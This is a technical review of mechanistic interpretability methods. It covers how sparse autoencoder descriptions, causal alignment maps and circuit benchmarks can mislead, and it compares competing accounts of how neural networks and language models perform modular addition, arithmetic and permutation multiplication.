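Researchers often use features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, as the parts of an explanation. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept. To check this automatically, researchers have one language model write a description of a feature from examples of text that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict which tokens in other examples activate the feature.

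In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of them, some of which kept the trained embeddings. Descriptions of the autoencoders' features were often about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger sizes. As a control, they gave the trained network a new random embedding every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation. Accuracy then fell almost to chance, so the test can detect activations with no consistent relation to the text.

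Random weights can preserve structure that is already in the text. If an input x is a sum of a few features z, so that x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which is still a sum of the same few features. A network's other operations are more complicated, but random networks that included them also produced sparse structure in toy experiments.

The features from trained and random networks differed in complexity. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is each token's share of the feature's total activation. In trained networks, entropy increased in later layers, as expected if the features were becoming more abstract. In random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not increase in this way, and many features responded to only one or a few tokens.

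Other researchers have distinguished trained networks from random ones more successfully. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In another study, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random networks. Heap and colleagues' own results show that a high average description score is poor evidence of a learned computation unless random networks score lower. They do not argue that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained networks.

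### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Probes and autoencoders only observe activations, but causal tests can also succeed on random networks. To test a proposed algorithm, researchers have to decide which activations hold its variables. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so they often train an alignment map φ, a reversible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates. They take some of these coordinates from the source input, keep the rest from the base input, and convert the result back:

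h′ = φ⁻¹(base coordinates, with the chosen ones taken from the source)

The network then continues its computation from h′. The usual method, distributed alignment search, restricts φ to rotations of the activations and trains φ so that the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on φ, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

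- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite, as with strings of text.
- Every layer has different activations for different inputs, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

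These assumptions let the map work somewhat like a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation even if the network does nothing similar.

The proof doesn't establish whether such a map can be learned from a limited amount of data, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried to train some. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. With a flexible map, even a network with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. For indirect object identification (IOI), they used an algorithm that records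 which of the two names is repeated. Its IIA reached 100% on random Pythia networks of all four sizes tested. These networks can't do the task, so they don't meet the last assumption.

Flexible maps also failed to separate rival algorithms in a network where the right answer was known. The task was to combine three yes-or-no conditions, and there were two candidate algorithms:

(a and b) or (b and c)

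b and (a or c)

The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a network to store the first algorithm's intermediate steps in its second layer. With rotations, the first algorithm had an almost perfect IIA in that layer, and the second had about 0.75. When they trained another network to use the second algorithm, the first scored about 0.65. With flexible maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks.

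Testing on held-out data solves part of this problem. In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training set. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on a random Pythia-410m but worked perfectly on the trained one. In the task with three conditions, however, the wrong algorithm fitted even inputs that the map had never seen. Testing on new inputs can therefore reveal that a map has memorised its training data, but not that it has learned to carry out the rival algorithm itself.

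### Which maps to allow

In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem for physical systems. They argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, claims that a system carries out a particular computation become trivial. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that the choice of mapping matters. In their account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps.

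One of their examples shows how much can depend on which maps a researcher allows. One system checks whether each of two pairs matches, then compares the two results. A second system checks only the first pair, then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Comparing that answer with the result of the first check reveals whether the second pair matches, so a reversible map can turn the second system's variables into those of the first. No linear map can do this, because whether two yes-or-no values are equal is not a linear function of them. A researcher who allows only linear maps would therefore count the two accounts as rivals, even though someone who allows any reversible map could treat them as descriptions of the same system.

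The argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily use information that can be read out linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard list many studies that located variables with linear maps, and wrote in 2025 that no one had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, where a vector's size encodes a symbol's position. A search restricted to linear maps would miss this mechanism.

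Sutter, Minder and colleagues found some indirect support for linear maps. As Pythia-410m learned the IOI task, the IIA for rotations rose roughly in line with the network's accuracy, whereas the IIA for the most flexible map was almost perfect throughout. This makes the rotations look more informative, but they acknowledge they can't formally justify that intuition.

### Dormant pathways

Even a map that only rotates the activations can give a misleading result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described such a case. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains its geometry, which involves two perpendicular directions in the space of activations. Activations along the first, the idle direction, differ between the two kinds of input, but nothing later in the network uses that difference. Later parts of the network would respond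 to a change along the second, the dormant direction, but ordinary inputs never produce one.

For example, suppose three numbers (d, s, r) describe an activation. On inputs where the answer is "yes", d and r are both 1, and on "no" inputs they are both −1. The value of s is always 0. The network answers "yes" if r + 2s is positive, so r carries the information, d is idle and s is dormant. A researcher swaps the activation along a diagonal direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines d and s:

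h′ = h(base) + [(h(source) − h(base)) · v] v

If the base is a "no" input and the source is a "yes" input, this swap adds (1, 1, 0) to the base activation. The table compares it with other swaps.

| What the researcher swaps | Activation afterwards | r + 2s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | No |
| d, the idle direction | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | No |
| s, the dormant direction | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | No |
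| The diagonal | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | Yes |
| r, the direction the network uses | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | Yes |

The diagonal also works in the opposite case and does nothing when both inputs have the same answer, so it would get a perfect score on an interchange test, just like r.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues objected that a real variable can also have an idle part. An earlier layer might write a variable along the diagonal while later layers read only s. The diagonal would then have an unused part, but the network would still store the variable along it. So an idle part doesn't show that an explanation is wrong.

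The two cases differ on ordinary inputs. If the network writes along the diagonal, s varies with the answer, and holding it constant should damage the behaviour unless there is a backup. In the dormant case, s is always 0, so fixing it at 0 changes nothing. A researcher can therefore accept Wu and colleagues' objection and still use this check to detect a dormant pathway.

### Joining two unrelated directions

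The check can miss a related problem when the second direction is normally active. Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that a map can join a direction that separates inputs by one property to a direction that controls a different output, which they call a parasite feature. In one experiment, they looked in Pythia-1b for a rule that English doesn't have, where male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones. Their trained map made plural verbs more likely when the source sentence had a female subject, as though the network used this rule.

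They proved that an invertible linear map can always do this if the inputs are sufficiently well separated. Suppose the two classes of input lie at least 2δ apart along the first direction. When the source and base belong to different classes, the swap has to move the activation far enough along the second to change the output. A shift of m + t is always enough, where m is the largest value that ordinary activations have in that direction and t is the threshold for changing the output. When both inputs belong to the same class, the shift must be smaller than g, the smallest gap between any activation and the threshold. If activations within a class differ by at most w along the first direction, a suitable map exists when

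g / w > (m + t) / 2δ

This condition does not require the network to use the first direction to control the second. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

In their second experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested a more plausible explanation, the carry variable from Mueller and colleagues' addition example. Rotations could not locate this variable in Llama-3.1-8B. After the team added a linear transformation of just two dimensions following the rotation, swaps changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts.

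To see how the map did this, the researchers moved activations to different points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the answer changed. One diagonal separated sums that need a carry from those that don't, and moving along the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer by 10. In a comparison with real subject-verb agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. Removing both dimensions from Llama lowered its addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The researchers could also use the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry variable shouldn't allow.

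These results are strong but not conclusive evidence that the method had not located a carry variable that Llama uses, despite the high IIA. A backup mechanism could have compensated for the removed dimensions. The researchers also have no general definition of when two directions are causally unrelated. The lack of a definition matters more for carrying and adding ten than for gender and verb number, which have no connection in English.

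### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can check a method on a network built to contain a known circuit. The compiler Tracr translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know where each step is carried out. Discovery algorithms perfectly recovered the circuit in Miller and colleagues' compiled network once the settings matched.

Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. InterpBench, a set of test networks published in 2024, instead trains each network to implement a known algorithm. The training rewards the network when interchange interventions on chosen components give the outputs that the algorithm predicts, and penalises it when components outside the circuit affect the output. The resulting weights are more realistic, and the circuit is still known.

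Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench networks to test whether faithfulness can identify a known circuit. The known circuits matched their networks' answers on at least 97.3% of held-out prompts. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 0% to 9.3% of pairs that compared a known circuit with an edited one, depending on the network, and the average loss in accuracy was at most 0.34 percentage points. Under zero ablation, it misranked up to 77.2% of these pairs, and the average loss reached 61 percentage points in one network.

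Faithfulness could identify the correct circuit and still misrank incorrect ones. In one network, it never misranked the known circuit against an edited one, but it misranked 4.5% of pairs of edited circuits under resampling and 18.2% under zero ablation. This matters for real networks because the correct circuit may not be among the candidates.

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, mainly uses pretrained language models, whose circuits nobody planted. It ranks circuit discovery methods by the faithfulness of their circuits at different sizes, and methods for locating variables by IIA. Methods based on attribution or on learning which edges to keep did best at finding circuits, and distributed alignment search did best at locating variables. But these rankings have the same weaknesses as the scores they are based on. A method that located the carry variable in Llama with the extra linear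 step would score higher than one limited to rotations, even though it had found a parasite feature.

Success on planted circuits may not carry over to language models. InterpBench training suppresses effects from outside the circuit, so it discourages the backup mechanisms that make ordinary networks hard to explain. A person could also write down the planted algorithm, which favours methods that start from a proposed algorithm. Even a known circuit can depend on how it is represented. InterpBench specifies which components to keep, but Geng and colleagues found that copying only the listed edges between them could leave out contributions the network needed, so they had to keep every outgoing connection from each component. A method's failure on a planted circuit is therefore more informative than its success, provided the method and the benchmark define a circuit in the same way.

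### Running a search on two halves of the data

Researchers could also adapt the half-set procedure from cryo-EM. They would split the prompts into two groups that share no names, templates or donor prompts, fix the settings in advance, and use each group separately to search for a circuit. They would combine the groups only after comparing the two results.

Some overlap between the circuits would occur by chance. Two random selections of 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would share about 31 edges (1,000²/32,491), for a Jaccard index of 0.016. Two random selections of 10,000 would share about 3,078, for an index of 0.18. The researchers should also run each circuit on the other group's prompts to test whether it transfers.

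If the circuits agree by both measures, the result probably doesn't depend on the particular prompts in either half. This is less reassuring than agreement between two cryo-EM maps, because microscope images contain independent noise, while both circuit searches examine the same weights. As the number of prompts grows, the searches will tend to give the same answer even if the method is biased. For example, if zero ablation makes the wrong circuit look best, it can do so in both halves. If a network has two sufficient pathways and the search always breaks ties in favour of the first, both searches will miss the second. A search may also give consistent results on a network that has learned nothing, so random networks are a useful check here too.

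The circuits found on the two halves of the prompts can disagree for more than one reason. If each circuit works only on its own half, the search has probably overfitted, or the network may use different mechanisms for the two halves. If one half gives pathway A, the other gives pathway B, and each works on all the prompts, the network may contain both. Ablating A, B and both together in the whole network would test this.

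## Rival accounts of how networks add

Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how small networks learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 gives 1. In general, the answer c is the remainder after dividing a + b by n. The proposed algorithms are short formulas, so anyone can work out where their predictions differ. Researchers also disagree about how language models do ordinary addition, but the proposals there are less complete.

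### Two algorithms on a circle

Networks that learn this task often arrange the numbers around a circle. For a whole number f, called the frequency, the number a sits at the angle θa = 2πfa/n, and the network represents it by the point

E(a) = (cos θa, sin θa)

When the frequency f is 1, the numbers are arranged in order around a circle, as on a clock face. When f is 5, each number is five places further around the circle than the one before. A network typically uses several frequencies at once, each with its own circle.

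In the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described in 2023, the network adds the two angles. It has only their cosines and sines to work with, so it needs the identities

cos(θa + θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

sin(θa + θb) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb

Together these give the point (cos 2πf(a+b)/n, sin 2πf(a+b)/n), which is where a + b belongs on the circle. The network then compares this point with the point for each candidate answer c:

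Clock logit = cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The logit is 1 for the right answer. The identities multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, so the network needs a component that can multiply. An attention head can do this because it multiplies what it copies by attention weights that also depend on the input.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described an alternative that avoids this multiplication. In the Pizza algorithm, the network adds the two points instead of the angles:

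E(a) + E(b) = 2 cos((θa − θb)/2) · (cos((θa + θb)/2), sin((θa + θb)/2))

On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 4 give a point in the direction of 3, while 9 and 9 give one in the direction of 9. Both pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and every other pair with that sum also gives a point on the line through 3 and 9. Each sum has its own line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices like a pizza.

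To turn a line into an answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the point is on. Absolute values achieve both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and an MLP can easily compute absolute values. The result is approximately

Pizza logit = |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The Pizza logit differs from the Clock logit only in its first factor. For the right answer, the second factor is 1, so the Clock logit is always 1, while the Pizza logit depends on a − b. If n is 59 and f is 1, the Pizza logit is 1 when a and b are equal but only 0.03 when they are 29 apart. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle cancel out, so on a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both give the centre, although the sums are different. A Pizza network therefore needs more than one circle. With f = 2, numbers 29 apart are at almost the same point, and the first factor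 is close to 1.

### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary trained attention. The other had constant attention, so it always drew equally on both numbers and could not use attention to multiply. They compared the networks with two measures.

The first, distance irrelevance, tests whether the logit of the right answer depends on a − b:

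q = (average spread of correct logits among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread of all correct logits)

Spread here means standard deviation. q is 0 if a − b accounts for all the variation and close to 1 if it accounts for none. The network with constant attention scored 0.17, and the one with trained attention 0.85.

A perfect Clock would give every right answer the same logit, so there would be no variation to measure. The score of 0.85 shows that a − b explains little of the variation in this network's correct logits, but the fact that they vary at all shows that the network departs from the ideal formula. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the network's circles, its correct logits varied with a + b, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. They suspected that the final step of the algorithm was imperfect.

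The second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects of small changes to the two embeddings:

s = average over (a, b, c) of the cosine similarity between ∂Q/∂E(a) and ∂Q/∂E(b)

Q is the logit of answer c. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum E(a) + E(b), so the same small change to either embedding has the same effect on Q, and s is 1. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing E(a) depends on E(b), so the two gradients generally differ. The measured value of s was 99.37% for the network with constant attention and 33.36% for the one with trained attention.

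Restricting each network to one circle gave more direct evidence. The network with constant attention fell to 32.8% accuracy and got every sum wrong at certain values of a − b, as the Pizza account predicts. The accuracy of the network with trained attention did not depend on a − b.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between these two extremes. As they made attention more constant, the networks switched quite sharply from Clock-like to Pizza-like scores. Wider networks stayed Pizza-like with less constant attention than narrower ones did. Some networks may have combined the two algorithms, and many did not arrange the numbers in a circle at all.

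### A shared template

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by finding the sum's two remainders separately and combining them.

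A prime number such as 59 can't be split up this way, so McCracken and colleagues propose an approximate version. The neurons for one frequency respond to a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Another frequency arranges the numbers differently, so its neurons respond to a different group. The right answer is the one that all the frequencies support:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), summed over the frequencies f

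They proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n. For n = 59, their bound implies that four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. For n = 5,900, eight are enough. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

This account is compatible with both Clock and Pizza because it doesn't specify how the neurons for each frequency combine a and b. It conflicts with the claim that the two networks have nothing in common, but it can't show which of them adds angles and which adds points.

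### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went further and argued that the networks with constant and trained attention learn the same algorithm. They took the two networks Zhong and colleagues released and grouped the neurons in each MLP by frequency. For each group, they recorded the neurons' values before the activation function on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which they varied most. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance.

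Two components would also be enough for a Clock, since a circle is two-dimensional, so the evidence against the Clock is the shape the pairs formed. If the network had already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would land on one point of a circle, and the middle would be empty. Instead, the pairs filled a disc in both networks, as they do when a network adds the points.

The disc follows from a simple description of the neurons. McCracken and colleagues had found that neurons in the first layer mostly compute a sum of two waves, cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ), where φ and ψ are fixed. If φ and ψ are equal, this can be rewritten as

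(cos θa + cos θb) cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) sin φ

Every neuron in the group is then a mixture of the same two quantities, which are the coordinates of E(a) + E(b). If φ and ψ differ, the neurons depend on four quantities (cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb), and the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side instead of summed. In those networks, four components each explained about 25% of the variance. When they trained hundreds more networks, φ and ψ were usually close to equal with either kind of attention.

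These results are strong evidence that the released "Clock" network doesn't finish adding the angles before its MLP, but weaker evidence that the two networks use the same algorithm. In networks with trained attention, some neurons also contained a wave that depends on a + b, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute to attention acting as a weak source of non-linearity. The two kinds of network had overlapping values of gradient symmetricity, but the difference was very strong by the paper's own statistical comparison.

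The disc also doesn't explain one of the earlier results. A network that relied entirely on a disc should fail on nearly opposite numbers when it has only one circle, yet the accuracy of the network with trained attention did not depend on a − b. The remaining 1% of the variance may explain this, because a component can vary little and still have a large effect on the output. One test would be to restrict the network to one circle, remove the remaining components and check whether it now fails on opposite numbers.

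### When the wrong formula fits well

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found networks that don't use the Pizza algorithm. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 with a range of learning rules and checked which formula described the logits. They first generated artificial logits from each formula and fitted the other formula to them, which explained 81% of the variance in both cases.

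This number follows from the formulas themselves. The factor that distinguishes Pizza from Clock has the form |cos x|, which has an average of 2/π and an average square of 1/2. Replacing it with a constant therefore still captures

(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81

of the variance. A researcher who tried only the Clock formula on a Pizza network could thus report a good fit. Zhong and colleagues' results include a case like this. With one circle left in the network with constant attention, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the logits, and only the comparison with Pizza, which explained 99%, showed that it was the wrong formula.

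Sager and colleagues ran two other tests, and both results count clearly against Pizza. The first measured how much the fit improved when they added the Pizza formula to the Clock formula. The improvement was 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits, 0.001 for noise, and at most 0.0012 for the trained networks. The second test was distance irrelevance, which was above 0.97 in every network they checked.

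They don't show that the networks follow the Clock formula exactly. The formula explained 57% of the variance in networks trained in the standard way, and between 42% and 90% with the two main alternatives. Still, for the standard networks and one of the alternatives, the fitted formula alone gave the right answer to every held-out sum.

Sager and colleagues' findings don't conflict with those of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, because the two groups studied different networks. Sager and colleagues' networks had no attention and received the two numbers as separate inputs side by side. Judging by how they received their inputs, these networks most resemble the MLPs that formed a torus, whose neurons responded about equally strongly whatever the difference between a and b. Looking for a torus in Sager and colleagues' networks would test this comparison directly.

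| Account | Shape in the first MLP layer | Does confidence depend on a − b? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Circle | No |
| Pizza | Disc | Yes |
| Torus | Torus | Little or not at all |
| Approximate Chinese remainder | Any of these | Either |

The table also shows that "Clock" can refer to two claims, one about the first layer and one about the logits. A network with a torus in its first layer can add the angles later, so its logits may follow the Clock formula even though its first layer doesn't contain a circle. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of such a network and still disagree about whether it is a Clock.

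### Four accounts of addition in language models

Researchers have proposed at least four accounts of how language models add, based on different networks and prompts:

| Account | Language models | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trigonometric addition | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Bag of heuristics | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B |
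| Parallel pathways | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Short sums such as 36 + 59 |
| Base-10 addition | Llama-3.1-8B | Months, weekdays, hours, and sums of two numbers from 1 to 100 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that language models add using a form of the Clock algorithm. They found that the activations for a number *a* fit a combination of nine quantities: *a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The cosine and sine with period 10 give the last digit, those with period 2 show whether the number is odd or even, and *a* gives its approximate size. The paper calls this pattern a generalised helix, because a helix combines a line with a circle.

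"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses a helical representation of numbers by changing the first number in a sum and then restoring information about the original number. Restoring the full activation at the best layer raised the original answer's logit by 8.34. Replacing the activation with the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the first nine principal components and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

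In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines inside the MLPs, which is the step that distinguishes Clock from Pizza. Their evidence therefore supports a helix for the sum but does not show how the network builds it.

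Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same language models. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama3-8B to do arithmetic. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule, such as responding when the first number is even or when the result is between 150 and 180. Each one slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit its rule, and the right answer gets the highest logit because it fits the most rules. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and regard the periodic patterns as only part of it.

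When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and fell less on other prompts. Both the bag of heuristics and the helix predict this. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 3 is a heuristic by their definition, but it also reads one position on the circle with period 10, so removing it should harm the same sums on either account.

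The two studies also share much of their evidence. Both found that a few attention heads move the numbers to the end of the prompt, where a small fraction of the neurons in the middle and later MLPs compute the answer. Both studied only language models that treat each number as a single token. A language model that processes numbers one digit at a time must also combine the digits, so neither account would apply to it unchanged.

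Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a third description. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out that it ends in 5. Together they gave 95. This description fits both other accounts. The last digit corresponds to the circle with period 10, and the estimate could come from the longer period and the linear part of the helix, or from heuristics that respond to ranges.

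### Adding months in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a case where two accounts predict different intermediate results. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Language models are known to arrange months in a circle, so Llama might move six places around the circle from August to February. Or it might treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14, and then convert 14 into February. Both methods give the same answer, but only the second involves the number 14.

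Feucht and colleagues located the part of the activations that holds the result and copied it from the month question into an ordinary sum. Llama then tended to output 14. Across all swaps, it output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and the swap never made it more likely to output a month. Copying from questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. Even when Llama got a month question wrong, it had often computed the right sum. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 to a month question, tended to produce February.

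They found the relevant activations with distributed alignment search, which can join directions that the network doesn't connect. That is unlikely to explain the result here, because they ran the search separately for each task and never trained it to turn a month into a number, so the swaps between tasks are held-out interventions. As further evidence, Llama combines the two inputs at layer 18, but the month circle for the answer can't be reliably detected at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25.

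Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that do most of the adding. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer's MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and they include almost all the important neurons for months, weekdays and hours. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow, and together the arrows point to the sum on that group's circle. For 18 + 4, the groups with periods 5 and 20 both point to 2, as expected for 22.

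The helix and the bag of heuristics can describe the same computation at different levels of detail. A single neuron may follow a simple rule, such as responding only when the starting hour is a multiple of five, while the group as a whole represents the sum modulo 5.

### Tests that could separate the accounts

The accounts still conflict over whether later layers use one stored sum or many rules that each depend on the original numbers. Replacing only the stored sum can help settle this. For example, a researcher could copy the sum from a run on 23 + 45 into a run on 12 + 31, leaving the other activations unchanged. If later layers use the stored sum, the answer should be 68. If many rules still respond to 12 and 31, the output should still partly favor the original answer, 43.

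Feucht and colleagues' search included swaps like this, and after layer 18 these swaps produced the predicted answer almost every time. The evidence therefore favours a stored sum in Llama-3.1-8B for additions up to 200, but it doesn't settle the question for larger numbers or other operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix did worse than nine principal components on integer division and on multiplication by 1.5, so heuristics may explain those operations better.

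Another test concerns neurons that respond to a range of answers. If a neuron active between 150 and 180 follows a wave with a period of 100, it should also respond between 250 and 280, and again every 100 after that. If it follows a rule about one range, it should respond only within that range. Sums of two numbers below 100 cover less than two full periods, so the two possibilities are hard to tell apart. Llama3-8B represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so a researcher could check ten periods.

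Researchers can test the parallel-pathways account by removing one pathway at a time. Without the short periods, a language model should get the size of the answer about right but the last digit wrong. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons with period 2 from Llama, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, odd instead of even or the reverse. This fits the pathways that Anthropic described, but it is evidence about Llama, not Claude. It also doesn't count against the helix account, which leads to the same prediction.

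These tests don't show whether language models compute the sum by adding angles or points. Llama's MLPs multiply two sets of values, which could provide the multiplication that a Clock needs. On months, weekdays and hours, each set depended on a different input in about 17 of the 28 neurons. But on ordinary sums, both sets depended on both inputs in all 28, so the pattern is only suggestive of a Clock.

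Researchers could also test language models for the dependence on a − b that separates the two algorithms in small networks. On the circle with period 10, numbers whose last digits differ by 5 are opposite each other. If a language model adds the points, its signal for the answer's last digit should almost vanish for 12 + 37 and be at full strength for 12 + 32. If it adds the angles, the signal should be equally strong for both.

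## Rival accounts of group multiplication, compared by proof

Addition on a clock face is an example of a group, a set of operations in which any two combine into another in the set and each has an opposite that undoes it. In 2023 and 2024, two teams trained the same kind of small network on another group, the rearrangements of five objects, and published conflicting explanations of how it worked. A third team then proposed its own explanation and compared it with the earlier ones by trying to turn each into a proof of the network's accuracy.

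### Rearranging five objects

A permutation rearranges the objects in five numbered places. There are 120 permutations, and doing one after another gives one of the 120. The result can depend on the order. Suppose y swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and x swaps the objects in places 2 and 3. Doing y and then x, written xy, moves the object in place 1 to place 3, while doing x and then y moves it to place 2. The network receives any two permutations x and y and has to output xy, so it has 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

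Cosets are a way of sorting permutations. Of the 120 permutations of five objects, 24 leave the object in place 5 where it is. These form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives one of the 24. Another 24 move that object to place 1, another 24 to place 2, and so on. These five sets are the subgroup's cosets on one side. Its five cosets on the other side sort permutations by which object ends up in place 5.

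A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. The sign representation assigns a single number, 1 if the permutation is made from an even number of swaps and −1 if it is made from an odd number. The standard representation is easier to picture with four objects than with five. With one object at each corner of a tetrahedron, every permutation is a rotation or reflection, which a 3 × 3 matrix describes. The five-object version needs a similar shape with five corners in four dimensions, so its matrices are 4 × 4. The permutations of five objects have seven irreducible representations, meaning ones that don't split into smaller ones.

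### Multiplying matrices or detecting cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and compares the result with each possible answer z:

logit(z) = tr( ρ(xy) · ρ(z⁻¹) )

Here z⁻¹ undoes z, and tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. In the standard representation, this sum is one less than the number of objects that xy and z move to the same place. It is 4 when z is the right answer and at most 2 otherwise. The Clock algorithm is this method applied to modular addition.

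In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used the standard representation, seven used the sign and two were never active. When they removed the part of the activations that matched the standard matrix for xy, the network did worse than guessing. But they worked out how neurons could do the multiplication only for one-dimensional representations such as the sign.

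Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign. They noticed instead that the amount each permutation contributed to a neuron took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup. One of their examples is a neuron that checks whether xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1:

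| Place k | Contribution of x, if it moves the object in place k to place 1 | Contribution of y, if it moves the object in place 5 to place k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

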